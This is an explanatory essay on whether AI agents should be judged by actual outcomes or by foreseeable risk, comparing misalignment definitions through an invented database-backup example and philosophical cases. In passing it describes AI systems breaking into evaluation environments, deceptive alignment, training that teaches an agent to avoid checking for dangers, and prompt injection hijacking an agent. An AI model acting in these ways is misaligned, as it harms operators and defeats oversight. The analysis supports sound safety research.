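# Foreseeability, moral luck and epistemic standards in judging AI systems by outcomes

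## What is being judged when an AI system's action turns out badly?

An AI system can cause serious harm without aiming to and without having any information that suggested harm was likely. The people who review such a case afterwards know how it ended, which the system did not. They have to decide whether the outcome counts against the system, and in particular whether it shows that the system is misaligned, meaning that its aims or values do not match what the people it serves intend. Published definitions of misalignment differ on whether unforeseen harm counts.

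This problem is much older than computers. Philosophers call it moral luck, the puzzle that people seem to deserve more blame when the same conduct happens to end worse. Courts face a version of it whenever they decide whether a defendant was negligent. AI developers face it too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed break-ins by the company's Claude models mainly to a faulty test set-up, and Anthropic later called the same models' actions misaligned.

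### Agents, trajectories and misalignment

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. Developers combine models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an AI system. Some of these systems are agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, uses "AI agent" for an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, such as by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent may make dozens of choices on its own between receiving a person's instruction and causing damage.

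An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each step in a trajectory contains one call to the model, including its reasoning, message and tool use, along with the observations. A reviewer can therefore look at any step and see what information the agent had before it acted. Inquiries into human error seldom have such a full record. It is harder to tell how the agent interpreted that information because, as Anthropic points out, language models do not always write out everything they are thinking.

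BlueDot Impact, which runs a course on AI alignment, describes alignment as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend, and capability as a system's skill at whatever it is trying to do. By these definitions, a medical classifier that looks for rulers instead of medically relevant features is misaligned, while a medical system that tries to give accurate recommendations but gives dangerous ones lacks capability. Either could harm a patient in the same way, so a reviewer cannot tell from the harm alone which failure occurred. BlueDot Impact acknowledges that the two are often very hard to tell apart.

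An agent that acts in good faith on poor information does not fit either description well. It was trying to do what its users wanted, and it may have had all the skill the task called for, but it lacked a fact it needed.

### Four things a verdict can be about

Someone who says that a run "went wrong" may be judging the outcome, the action, the system that chose the action, or the people who built or deployed the system. A case in Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* shows that these can merit different judgments. Chen stands beside a light switch while Gomez hunts for her wallet. Chen believes, and all her evidence indicates, that flipping the switch will turn on the light and do nothing else. In fact, flipping it will set off a bomb and kill twenty innocent people.

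Everyone agrees that flipping the switch has a terrible outcome, but philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong. Those whom Graham calls Objectivists generally hold that it is, because it kills innocent people and Chen could have left the switch alone. Subjectivists generally hold that it is not, because from Chen's perspective it hurts no one. Objectivists still do not blame Chen, whom they compare to someone who wrongly takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom but had no way of knowing. Graham adds on their behalf that Chen would deserve blame for *refusing* to flip the switch, since as far as she knew she would be denying Gomez help that had no downside. The responsibility of whoever rigged the bomb, a person the story leaves out, is a separate question that neither camp discusses.

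The same separation works for AI systems. Judging the outcome means determining how much damage there is to repair. Judging the action means deciding whether another agent in the same position should do the same thing. Judging the system means considering what it would do in many situations, most of which have never come up. Calling a system misaligned is a judgment of this third kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines misalignment as a propensity, and a single action is at most evidence of a propensity. Judgments of the developers or deployers depend on what they knew, tested and allowed.

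It takes an argument to conclude that the agent acted wrongly because the records are gone, and a separate argument to conclude from the wrong action that the agent is misaligned.

### Three standards

A judgement *ex ante* uses only what was available before the action. A judgement *ex post* also uses knowledge of the result. There are three main candidates for a standard:

- Under the actual-outcome standard, an evaluator judges an action by the results it in fact had.
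- Under the expected-outcome standard, an evaluator judges an action by its possible results, each weighted by its probability when the agent acted.
- Under the reasonable-agent standard, an evaluator judges an action by whether a suitably careful agent in the same position would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it.

Only the actual-outcome standard is ex post, meaning that it judges an action using what happened afterwards. A reviewer who applies either of the other standards usually knows the result too, but has to reason as if they did not.

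The reasonable-agent standard depends on what "foreseen" means, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that the meat is rotten, and they fall ill. He did not foresee this, but he easily could have if he had paid attention. He therefore did wrong if foreseeable consequences matter, but not if only foreseen ones do. His son Don knows too little about food to realise that rotten meat makes people sick, and he feeds some to his little sister. The harm was likely, and a better-informed person could have predicted it, but Don could not.

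Whether Don's mistake was foreseeable therefore depends on the comparator, the person or system whose foresight and care set the standard. He falls short when compared with an adult, but not when compared with a child who knows as little as he does. For an AI agent, the comparator might be a human professional, another AI system, or the same system acting more carefully, and the choice can change the verdict.

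The expected-outcome standard has a gap of its own, because it requires probabilities and does not settle whose. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the distinction that helps here, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains it with variations on a baby and a piece of poisoned candy:

- A kind passer-by with no hint of the poison leaves the baby to enjoy the candy. The act is wrong relative to the facts, and only relative to the facts.
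- The passer-by sees a label with a warning that the candy is poisonous to infants, fails to draw the conclusion, and leaves the baby to it. Now the act is also wrong relative to the evidence, though still not relative to what the passer-by believes.
- A selfish passer-by who thinks the candy is harmless snatches it for fun and throws it in the dirt. This saves the child's life. It is wrong relative to the passer-by's beliefs and right relative to the facts.

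What was true, what the evidence supported and what the agent believed can thus all differ from one another. The expected-outcome standard can use either the probabilities the agent held (the belief-relative version) or those its evidence supported (the evidence-relative version). An agent that overlooks a warning in its own logs may pass the belief-relative version, but it fails the evidence-relative one if the warning was strong enough to make a precaution worthwhile. The reasonable-agent standard can require more than either version, since a careful agent sometimes gathers evidence it does not yet have.

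### An invented example: patching a database

Suppose an agent must patch a database. It can back up the records first, at a loss of 1 unit, or patch straight away. The patch is nearly always harmless, but if the database is in a certain rare state, patching without a backup destroys records worth 500 units. With a backup, the operator can restore everything, so the only loss is the 1 unit.

Let *p* be the probability of the rare state. Then:

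- expected loss without a backup: 500 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 500*p*
- expected loss with a backup: 1
- a backup pays when 500*p* > 1, that is, when *p* > 0.002

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The simplest way to combine them is by multiplying, which gives 500*p*.

If the agent's evidence includes a log of recent crashes and supports *p* = 0.01, the expected loss without a backup is 5 units, five times the 1 unit a backup uses. If the log is clean and the evidence supports *p* = 0.00001, the expected loss is 0.005 units, so a backup uses 200 times what it saves on average. Over 100,000 patches at *p* = 0.01, never backing up loses about 500,000 units, while always backing up uses 100,000. At *p* = 0.00001, never backing up loses about 500 units, while always backing up still uses 100,000.

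Suppose the agent always skips the backup and its estimate of *p* matches its evidence. It sends the database the same command in all four rows below, but skipping the backup is careless at *p* = 0.01 and well judged at *p* = 0.00001.

| Choice and result | Actual-outcome standard | Expected-outcome standard | Reasonable-agent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (*p* = 0.01), nothing lost | No fault | Fault | Fault |
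| Careless (*p* = 0.01), records lost | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Careful (*p* = 0.00001), nothing lost | No fault | No fault | No fault, unless a careful agent would have checked further |
| Careful (*p* = 0.00001), records lost | Fault | No fault | No fault, unless a careful agent would have checked further |

When the probability of a bad outcome is *p* = 0.01, about 99 careless patches in 100 end well, and an evaluator who looks only at results will pass all 99. When *p* = 0.00001, the same evaluator will fault the one patch in 100,000 that ends badly, although any agent with the same evidence ought to have made the same choice. A defender of the actual-outcome standard can soften this verdict as Graham's Objectivists do, by calling the action wrong and the agent blameless. But if the verdict on the action no longer applies to the agent, we can learn very little from it about whether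 the agent is misaligned.

The expected-outcome and reasonable-agent standards look almost alike in the table, but they can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the agent took its figure of 0.00001 from a summary page and never opened the full log, which contained an entry that would have raised the figure to 0.01. Skipping the backup was still the right choice under the expected-outcome standard, given the evidence the agent had. Under the reasonable-agent standard, the agent is at fault if a careful agent would have opened the log, even if no records are lost.

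The expected-outcome standard can account for this by treating the decision not to open the log as another action with its own expected loss, but only if something in the summary gave the agent a reason to doubt it. If nothing did, the calculation again uses *p* = 0.00001, and even perfect knowledge of the database's state would save at most about 0.005 units on average. Any check whose burden exceeds that fails the test. The evaluator must then either trust the calculation or hold that a careful agent would have looked anyway.

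The example makes evaluation easier by specifying *p* and the value of the records, since real trajectories rarely include either.

### What hangs on the verdict

The right fix depends on what a reviewer thinks went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (the agent's circumstances) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent understands information or makes decisions). Its example is an agent that sends a user's sensitive information to a third party because malicious text on a web page has hijacked its goals. Developers could screen the agent's inputs better or block it from websites known to contain such text. The cognitive error is the cause closest to the incident, but it arises from the other factors, so a reviewer who stops at "the agent decided badly" may miss the easier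 fix.

In the database example, one and the same loss of records could have several explanations:

- The crash log was in the trajectory and the agent skipped the backup anyway. The trouble is in how it chooses, and retraining is the natural response.
- A faulty monitoring tool reported a healthy database. Retraining would leave the tool broken; somebody needs to repair the agent's environment.
- Nobody had told the agent that the rare state exists. A sentence in its instructions might be enough.
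- The operator knew about the rare state and still let the agent loose on the only copy of the records. That raises the question of whether to hold a person or a company liable.

More than one of these can be true at once, and an innocent agent does not make an innocent operator.

Mistaken verdicts do harm whether they are too harsh or too lenient. A developer who penalises the agent for the one-in-100,000 loss pushes it towards giving up 1 unit to save 0.005, while rewarding the lucky patches at *p* = 0.01 encourages more gambling. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* argues more generally that even people who ultimately care only about outcomes should judge actions by what the agent should reasonably have anticipated, because the aim is to encourage sound calculation in future, not to reward lottery winners. Luck would average out over enough runs,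 but it can't in a review of one incident. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a careless agent's loss as bad luck and keep the agent in service, where at *p* = 0.01 it will destroy another set of records about once in every hundred patches.

None of this settles who should pay. The owner of the records is 500 units worse off whether the agent chose well or badly, and somebody has to bear that loss even if nobody was at fault.

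## Do current definitions of misalignment cover harm the system did not foresee?

Most current definitions of misalignment do not cover harm that the system had no way to foresee. If an agent destroys records because it lacked a fact that appeared nowhere in its evidence, the loss would count as a mistake or bad luck under most definitions and would not make the agent misaligned. The definitions differ, or are unclear, on agents that could have known better, such as one that misread its instructions or one that never opened the relevant log.

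These definitions need some interpretation before anyone can use them to judge a single accident, partly because researchers mostly wrote them to mark off a research problem or to sort risks by what would reduce them.

### Intent and impact

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment and said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. His usual example is an AI that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

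Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so unforeseen harm does not by itself make it misaligned. He compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. If an AI buys apples for its operator in the mistaken belief that the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do what the operator wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. By the same reasoning, the agent that patches the database after reading a clean log is aligned even if the records are lost.

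One argument for defining alignment this way is that a stricter definition may be impossible to meet. If an aligned system had to avoid every subgoal that turns out to be harmful, it would need perfect knowledge of the world, and no agent has that.

Other researchers had been using "alignment" more broadly, and some of them disliked the change. They worried that it reclassified urgent problems as "competence" problems, which people would take less seriously. A well-meaning AI might, for instance, persuade people with very convincing but wrong moral arguments, and so corrupt the values it was trying to serve. Christiano accepted that nobody should settle research priorities by choosing a definition, but he still wanted a separate word for the motivational problem so that people could compare it with the others. He also saw it as only part of the task, and in a talk on the state of the field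 he described how the pieces of alignment relate to the broader project of making AI go well.

Motive and competence are also harder to separate than they seem. Christiano granted that it may be meaningless to ask whether a very weak system is aligned, for example if it can't recognise or communicate with its operator. He also thought it was unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. We can't infer a system's motives from its training objective alone. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to maximise it.

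Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offered a definition in 2020 that does not mention motives at all. An agent is *impact aligned* if it does not take actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Hubinger kept the term "intent alignment" for something more technical. Roughly, he took the objective that an agent's behaviour appears to serve and asked whether an agent pursuing it without any mistakes would be impact aligned. He then added *capability robustness*, which an agent has if it performs well on that objective even in situations unlike its training. The two together are supposed to guarantee good behaviour:

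intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The one-in-100,000 loss of records is a somewhat difficult case for this formula. Suppose people learn of the loss and judge that skipping the backup was bad. The agent is then not impact aligned, so it must lack either intent alignment or capability robustness. It was trying to patch the database and keep the records safe, so it is intent aligned and must lack capability robustness. But skipping the backup was the right choice given the agent's evidence, so it would be odd to call it a failure of capability.

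This problem can be resolved in two ways. One is to require that a robust agent never be unlucky, which again requires perfect knowledge. The other is to have people judge the action ex ante, in which case skipping the backup was not bad and the agent is impact aligned after all. Hubinger's wording is compatible with both. So impact alignment covers unforeseeable harm only if people judge the action using what they learned afterwards, which makes it a less useful test of the system.

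### Knowing and not knowing at Google DeepMind

Current definitions differ on whether misalignment covers harm the system did not foresee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. It calls the harm a *mistake* if the system's outputs caused it fairly directly, but the system did not know they would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance and overloads it, which burns out the line and causes a power cut.

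Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense, which complicates the question of unforeseen harm. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a simple program that reads information off a model's internal activity) to detect it. A loan-assessment model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned in this sense, even if nothing in it resembles a thought about harming them.

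An *extrinsic* reason lies in the surroundings. Suppose an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. Shah and colleagues class this as a mistake because the harm depends on context the AI did not have. They say the same of an AI that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties.

Like the AI at the funeral, the database agent with the clean log made a mistake. The agent that read the crash log, put the probability of a loss at 0.01 and went ahead anyway is harder to classify. The loss depended partly on a rare state of the database, which is external to the agent, but also on the agent's willingness to gamble with the records, which no designer would endorse. It therefore seems more natural to call this agent misaligned than mistaken.

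However, both agents knew that the records might be lost. If knowing about any risk were enough to make the harm a knowing one, the careful agent would be misaligned too, as would anything else that acts under uncertainty. The definition needs a threshold, and Shah and colleagues do not give one. The expected-outcome standard could supply it by counting harm as knowing when the agent goes ahead despite recognising an expected loss greater than the burden of taking a precaution. This adds to the definition, but it fits their examples well enough.

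The definition also depends partly on the outcome, because behaviour counts as misaligned only if it causes harm. If 99 out of 100 careless patches end well, those 99 would not count, although the same willingness to take risks produced them. Yet Shah and colleagues also hold that the sources of misalignment are properties of the system, and that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a given input. The harm requirement is easiest to reconcile with these claims if harm draws attention to a problem that was also present in the runs that ended well.

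### Goals and execution at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has a different division. OpenAI lists three broad categories of risk:

- *Misaligned goals*: the assistant pursues the wrong objective. The cause may be misalignment, but it may also be a misunderstanding of the task, or a third party who misleads the assistant, for instance with instructions hidden in a website.
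- *Execution errors*: the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.
- *Harmful instructions*: the assistant causes harm simply by doing what a user or developer asked.

OpenAI's example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Christiano would call this assistant aligned if it was trying to help, but OpenAI puts it under misaligned goals. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that this leaves the category of execution errors narrow, and suggests dividing misaligned goals into subcategories, since a model may be trying to do the wrong thing for several reasons. OpenAI's own wording supports this, because OpenAI names misalignment as only one of the causes of a wrong objective. A misunderstanding can therefore belong under the heading "misaligned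 goals" without being misalignment in the stricter sense.

The agent with the clean log fits neither heading, because it had the right objective and made no error in pursuing it. It does not fit the category of harmful instructions either, because OpenAI's examples there are requests such as help with a violent act, and patching a database is an ordinary request. A harm that nobody could have foreseen seems to fall outside all three categories.

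OpenAI's rules of conduct, however, could count against the agent. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company added principles for agents that act in the world, under which an agent should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches. A backup makes the patch reversible, so a reviewer could fault the agent for skipping it even at *p* = 0.00001, where the expected-outcome standard favours skipping. The reviewer would still not be judging by results, because the agent would be equally at fault in the 99,999 patches that do no damage.

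*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model can follow that chain faithfully and still contribute to a bad outcome.

The three categories come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has updated twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes OpenAI describes mostly concern teenage users, and the rest concern false premises and models' capabilities and limits. OpenAI mentions no change to the categories.

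### The definitions applied to the database

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines misalignment as a propensity. The table applies this definition and the earlier ones to two cases in which the records are lost. In the first, the log was clean and the evidence supported *p* = 0.00001. In the second, the agent had read a log of recent crashes and knew that *p* was 0.01, but skipped the backup anyway.

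| Definition | What the system must want or know | Clean log, records lost | Crash log read, records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's intent alignment | An aligned system tries to do what its operator wants | Aligned | Misaligned if it did not care about the records; aligned if it weighed the risk badly |
| Hubinger's impact alignment | Nothing: the test is whether people would judge the action bad | Aligned if people judge ex ante; not aligned if they judge ex post and blame the action | Not aligned |
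| Shah and colleagues | A misaligned system knowingly causes harm, in a broad sense of "knowingly" | Mistake | Probably misaligned |
| OpenAI | A system with a misaligned goal pursues the wrong objective; one that makes an execution error understands the task | Neither | Misaligned goal if it did not grasp that the records mattered; execution error if it did |
| Bengio and colleagues | A misaligned system has a certain propensity | One loss does not settle it | Evidence of a propensity, if the agent would do it again |

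The clean-log loss counts against the agent only under an ex post reading of impact alignment. The definitions give different verdicts on the crash-log loss, and under two of them the verdict depends on why the agent skipped the backup.

### Why knowledge matters

The best argument for distinguishing mistakes from misalignment is that they need different remedies. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so the main remedy is to make systems more capable. Where the stakes are very high, they also suggest not using AI at all, having a separate system check that its actions are safe, or deploying it in stages as the stakes rise.

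For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training, then monitoring and limits on access in case the training fails. They compare a system whose training has failed to an untrusted insider in an organisation. Making the system more capable does not help and may make things worse. Shah and colleagues list improved capability as one of the factors behind *deceptive alignment*, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people do not want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. A reviewer who confuses misalignment with missing information may therefore prescribe something harmful. The power-grid agent needs the maintenance record, but a misaligned system would use the same record to pursue its goal more effectively.

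Shah and colleagues also expect severe harm, meaning harm to humanity on a large scale, to come from mistakes much less often than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already catches most mistakes. They allow for exceptions in military uses and in research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone realising. This argument is about which risks deserve research, so mistakes should matter no less to an operator who has lost a database. The categories are meant for harms of any size, though the paper adds that they can overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures.

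The line matters in practice too, as Anthropic's change of verdict on its Claude models' break-ins shows.

### An agent that avoids finding out

A knowledge requirement seems to reward ignorance. The agent that trusted the summary page and never opened the full log did not know about the danger. If that is enough to make the loss a mistake rather than misalignment, an agent can avoid being classed as misaligned by not checking for dangers.

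Training could produce an agent that leaves the log closed, without any scheming on its part. Suppose reviewers excuse every loss the agent did not foresee, and the developer trains the agent on their verdicts. An agent that opens the log and finds the entry warning of a possible loss can either make a backup, at a loss of 1 unit, or go ahead and face an expected penalty of 5 units, because the reviewers will blame it for any loss. An agent that leaves the log closed gives up nothing and faces no penalty. Training would therefore favour leaving the log closed, which scores at least 1 unit better every time, even though the operator loses 5 units on average where a backup would have taken 1.

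Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI trades on the stock market and its training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it is caught trading on inside information. The training may select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. They still class the system as misaligned, because the way it was rewarded produced this convenient belief. The agent with the closed log would be misaligned for the same reason if its training taught it not to look.

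A defender of intent alignment can reach that verdict without stretching the meaning of "know". Someone who wants the records to be safe also wants to find out whether they are in danger, at least when checking takes little effort. Christiano similarly wrote that when an aligned AI decides whether to ask if its operator prefers apples or oranges, it should weigh how much the answer matters, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The same weighing applies to opening a log. If an agent leaves the log closed because it gives the records too little weight, it is not really trying to do what the operator wants. Its ignorance is then *culpable ignorance*, which does not excuse the agent, because it is at fault for being ignorant. But the definition sets no standard for how hard an agent has to try.

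But checking well is also a skill. An agent may not realise that summary pages leave things out, or it may lose track of the log in the middle of a long task. It might care a great deal about the records but be bad at noticing when it has too little information. Christiano also allowed that an aligned AI may fail to understand when it is fine to interrupt its operator, and so avoid questions it ought to ask, which is a failure of competence on his definition.

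The broad sense of "know" does not remove the difficulty, because training produces poor skills as well as poor motives, and designers endorse neither. If every learned shortcoming counted as an intrinsic reason, nearly all incompetence would be misalignment. Shah and colleagues clearly don't want that, since they class it as a mistake rather than misalignment when an AI misses sarcasm and seriously suggests adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

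One way to keep Shah and colleagues' distinction is to ask why the agent didn't check the summary. The fault looks like misalignment if a probe could detect that the agent registered a reason to doubt the summary and carried on anyway, or if its training penalised checking. If it registered no doubt and nothing in its training discouraged checking, it lacked a skill. This reading goes beyond what Shah and colleagues wrote, and it would be hard to apply because few reviewers have a suitable probe.

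A trajectory that shows only a closed log could reflect lack of care or lack of skill, and distinguishing them requires further tests. Until someone runs those tests, a reviewer can fault the action under the reasonable-agent standard while leaving open whether the agent is misaligned.

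## Should the action be judged by what happened or by what could be expected?

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether an action's rightness depends on its actual results or on the results the agent had reason to expect. *Objectivists* hold that rightness depends on how things really are, whatever the agent believes, while *subjectivists* hold that it depends on the agent's beliefs. *Prospectivists* take a position in between, which Mason sums up in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) as choosing what it would be rational to choose given the agent's unavoidable limits on knowledge. Writers use these labels differently, and Graham also calls people subjectivists if they judge rightness by the agent's evidence.

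For a reviewer looking at a damaged database, objectivism supports the actual-outcome standard and prospectivism supports the expected-outcome standard.

People who think that more than consequences matters can also be objectivists. Spelman notes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists have all traditionally stated their theories in objectivist terms. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman discusses an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. If the borrower posts the book in good time but it gets lost, an objectivist is likely to say that they haven't done what they ought. Ross was an objectivist at first but later gave up the view.

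### The case for the actual outcome

The simplest argument for objectivism is that conscientious people care about outcomes. A doctor prescribes a drug because she wants the patient to get well. If she later learns that another drug would have worked better, she would naturally say she should have prescribed it. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, grants that objective rightness obviously has priority in a moral theory because it is the theory's ideal, but he thinks it has little practical importance.

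The way people give advice also seems to support objectivism. In a 2010 argument that Mason quotes, Graham imagines that he has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. and that all his evidence indicates it is not 6 p.m. A friend who knows about the promise, and knows that it *is* 6 p.m., tells him that he is obliged to turn on the light. If the friend is right, what Graham ought to do can't depend on his own beliefs or evidence. Graham also observes that when people get new information, they usually think they are learning what their obligations were all along.

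Mason replies that Graham has assumed what he needs to prove, since a subjectivist would deny that the friend's statement is straightforwardly true. She thinks the friend is summarising their own evidence. If a knowledgeable colleague tells a doctor to prescribe a certain drug, the doctor will ask what the evidence is, and so come to share it, rather than simply obey or answer that the advice is false given what she knows. Both accounts fit the way people talk, so I don't think conversations like these can show which is right.

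Objectivists can call an act wrong without blaming a person who, like Chen at the light switch, could not have known better. G. E. Moore separated wrongness from blame in 1912, and Parfit gives an extreme example. Some utilitarians say that Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly when they had him. This means only that having him would have been wrong if they had known what would follow. It doesn't imply that they were to blame, which would seem absurd.

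In 1984, Peter Railton drew another distinction that helps objectivists, between a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which actions are right, and a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing what to do. The two can differ even in everyday life, since a good night's rest consists in sleeping but trying hard to sleep is a poor way to get one. An objectivist can likewise hold that the right action is the one with the best results and still advise people to choose by some other method. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, describes a version of this view in which the criterion uses actual results and the decision procedure uses expected ones.

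This version has an odd result in the case of the database agent that reads a clean log and loses the records anyway. An objectivist would say that the agent acted wrongly but chose by the correct method, and should choose the same way next time.

### A drug that the doctor knows is not the best

Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case is a problem for objectivists because the sensible choice is one the agent *knows* is not the best. Jill is a doctor treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She has three drugs to choose from. One is safe and will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one would cure John and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

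Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, reports the numbers Zimmerman gave this case in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008). A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. On Jill's evidence, each risky drug has a 0.5 probability of curing John and a 0.5 chance of killing him.

| Jill's choice | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 40 | 40 |
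| Risky drug that would in fact cure John | (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25 | 50 |
| Risky drug that would in fact kill John | (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25 | −100 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

An objectivist who judges by results must say Jill should prescribe the drug that would cure John, since the cure has a value of 50 and the safe drug only 40. But nearly everyone who writes about the case thinks she should prescribe the safe drug. She can't follow the rule "do what will in fact be best" because she doesn't know which drug that is. She could instead choose whatever is *most likely* to be best, but each risky drug has a 50% chance of being best and the safe drug has none, so following this rule would mean gambling with John's life.

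The exact numbers don't matter much. If *q* is the probability that a risky drug cures John, its expected value is 50*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is greater than the safe drug's 40 only when *q* is above 14/15, or about 93%. So on these values, Jill should prefer the safe drug to any drug with more than about a 7% chance of killing him.

Parfit's miners case, adapted from Donald Regan, has the same structure. Floodwater has trapped ten miners in either shaft A or shaft B, and a rescuer has to close one of three floodgates before finding out which shaft they are in. The numbers below are lives saved.

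| Choice | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Expected lives saved, if each shaft is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Parfit concludes that the rescuer ought to close gate 3, although this is certain to be objectively wrong. Wherever the miners are, closing one of the other gates would have saved one more life.

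The database example has a milder form of the problem. When *p*, the probability of the rare state that destroys records, is 0.01, a backup turns out to have been unnecessary 99 times in 100. An evaluator who asks which choice had the best result would have to say the agent should not have made those 99 backups, which each used 1 unit for nothing. Yet always backing up saves 4 units per patch on average. So an evaluator who strictly applied the objectivist criterion would pass careless agents that got lucky and fault careful ones most of the time.

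### Can objectivists explain the drug case?

Jackson argued that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind, so a theory in ethics needs "a story from the inside". Objectivists have two good replies.

One reply to the objection that objectivist theories can't guide action is to ask what guiding action means. Graham complains that critics seldom explain how a moral theory is supposed to be usable, or by whom. He also points out that objectivist theories do guide action when the agent knows all the facts, so the objection works only if morality must give usable guidance in every situation.

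The other reply is that expected value is even harder to use. Feldman sets out the steps Jill would have to follow: list her alternatives and every possible outcome of each, give every outcome a value and a probability, multiply, add up, and compare. He found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States. With different doses and combinations, Jill has many millions of alternatives, each with at least thousands of possible outcomes. To work out expected value, she needs to know everything that each alternative *might* lead to and how likely it is, whereas to work out actual results she would need to know only what each alternative would lead to.

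I think Feldman is right that nobody can follow this procedure in full. But Jill doesn't need to, because she can see from a rough estimate that the risk is well above 7%. And someone reviewing an AI incident can look up what the agent destroyed but has to reconstruct the probabilities, so if ease of use were what mattered, reviewers should probably judge by results.

Zimmerman argues against objectivism from the premise that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Jill could be perfectly conscientious and prescribe the safe drug. But if objectivism were true, she would know that prescribing it was wrong. He concludes that objectivism is false.

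Smith raises two problems for this argument. Suppose Jill is not certain that objectivism is true but gives it a probability of 0.99998. She then thinks the safe drug is almost certainly the wrong choice, yet she should obviously prescribe it. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to run a risk of acting wrongly, so he has to say that the remaining 0.00002 of doubt is what allows Jill to prescribe the drug conscientiously, and it's hard to see why so small a doubt would matter that much.

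Smith also objects that the same argument refutes prospectivism. Harry is a doctor whose patient has a tremor. He can do nothing or try one of two treatments. He knows the worst that could happen with each option, but has no idea of the probabilities. If he does nothing, the patient might lose the use of a foot (−30 in Smith's numbers). With one treatment she might lose the use of her left hand (−110), and with the other her right hand (−160). A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but doesn't tell him which treatment does.

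Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing, because he would not risk the patient's hands. But he would then deliberately do what he knows to be wrong by Zimmerman's standard. Zimmerman's reasoning would therefore require us to give up prospectivism and adopt a rule of minimising the worst possible loss. Someone could then invent a case in which the agent lacks the information to apply that rule, and so on for each replacement. Smith concludes that the argument is defective and can't establish any account of what we ought to do.

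Mason accepts that prospectivism does no better than objectivism here, since both set goals that some agents can't work out how to meet. She argues instead that goodness belongs to states of affairs, however they came about, while rightness is about what an agent ought to do. A world in which John is completely cured is better than one in which he is partly cured, but it doesn't follow that it would have been right to gamble on a complete cure. Nearly everyone agrees about Jill because they think it is wrong to take a large risk of killing a patient for a small gain, so the risk itself must be part of what makes an action right or wrong.

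Feldman, an objectivist, describes a case like Jackson's and still insists that the right choice is whichever would in fact be best. Others say that "ought" has two senses, and that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug in one sense and the curing drug in the other. Graham rejects this compromise because he thinks a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking a single question. His own defence of objectivism is qualified.

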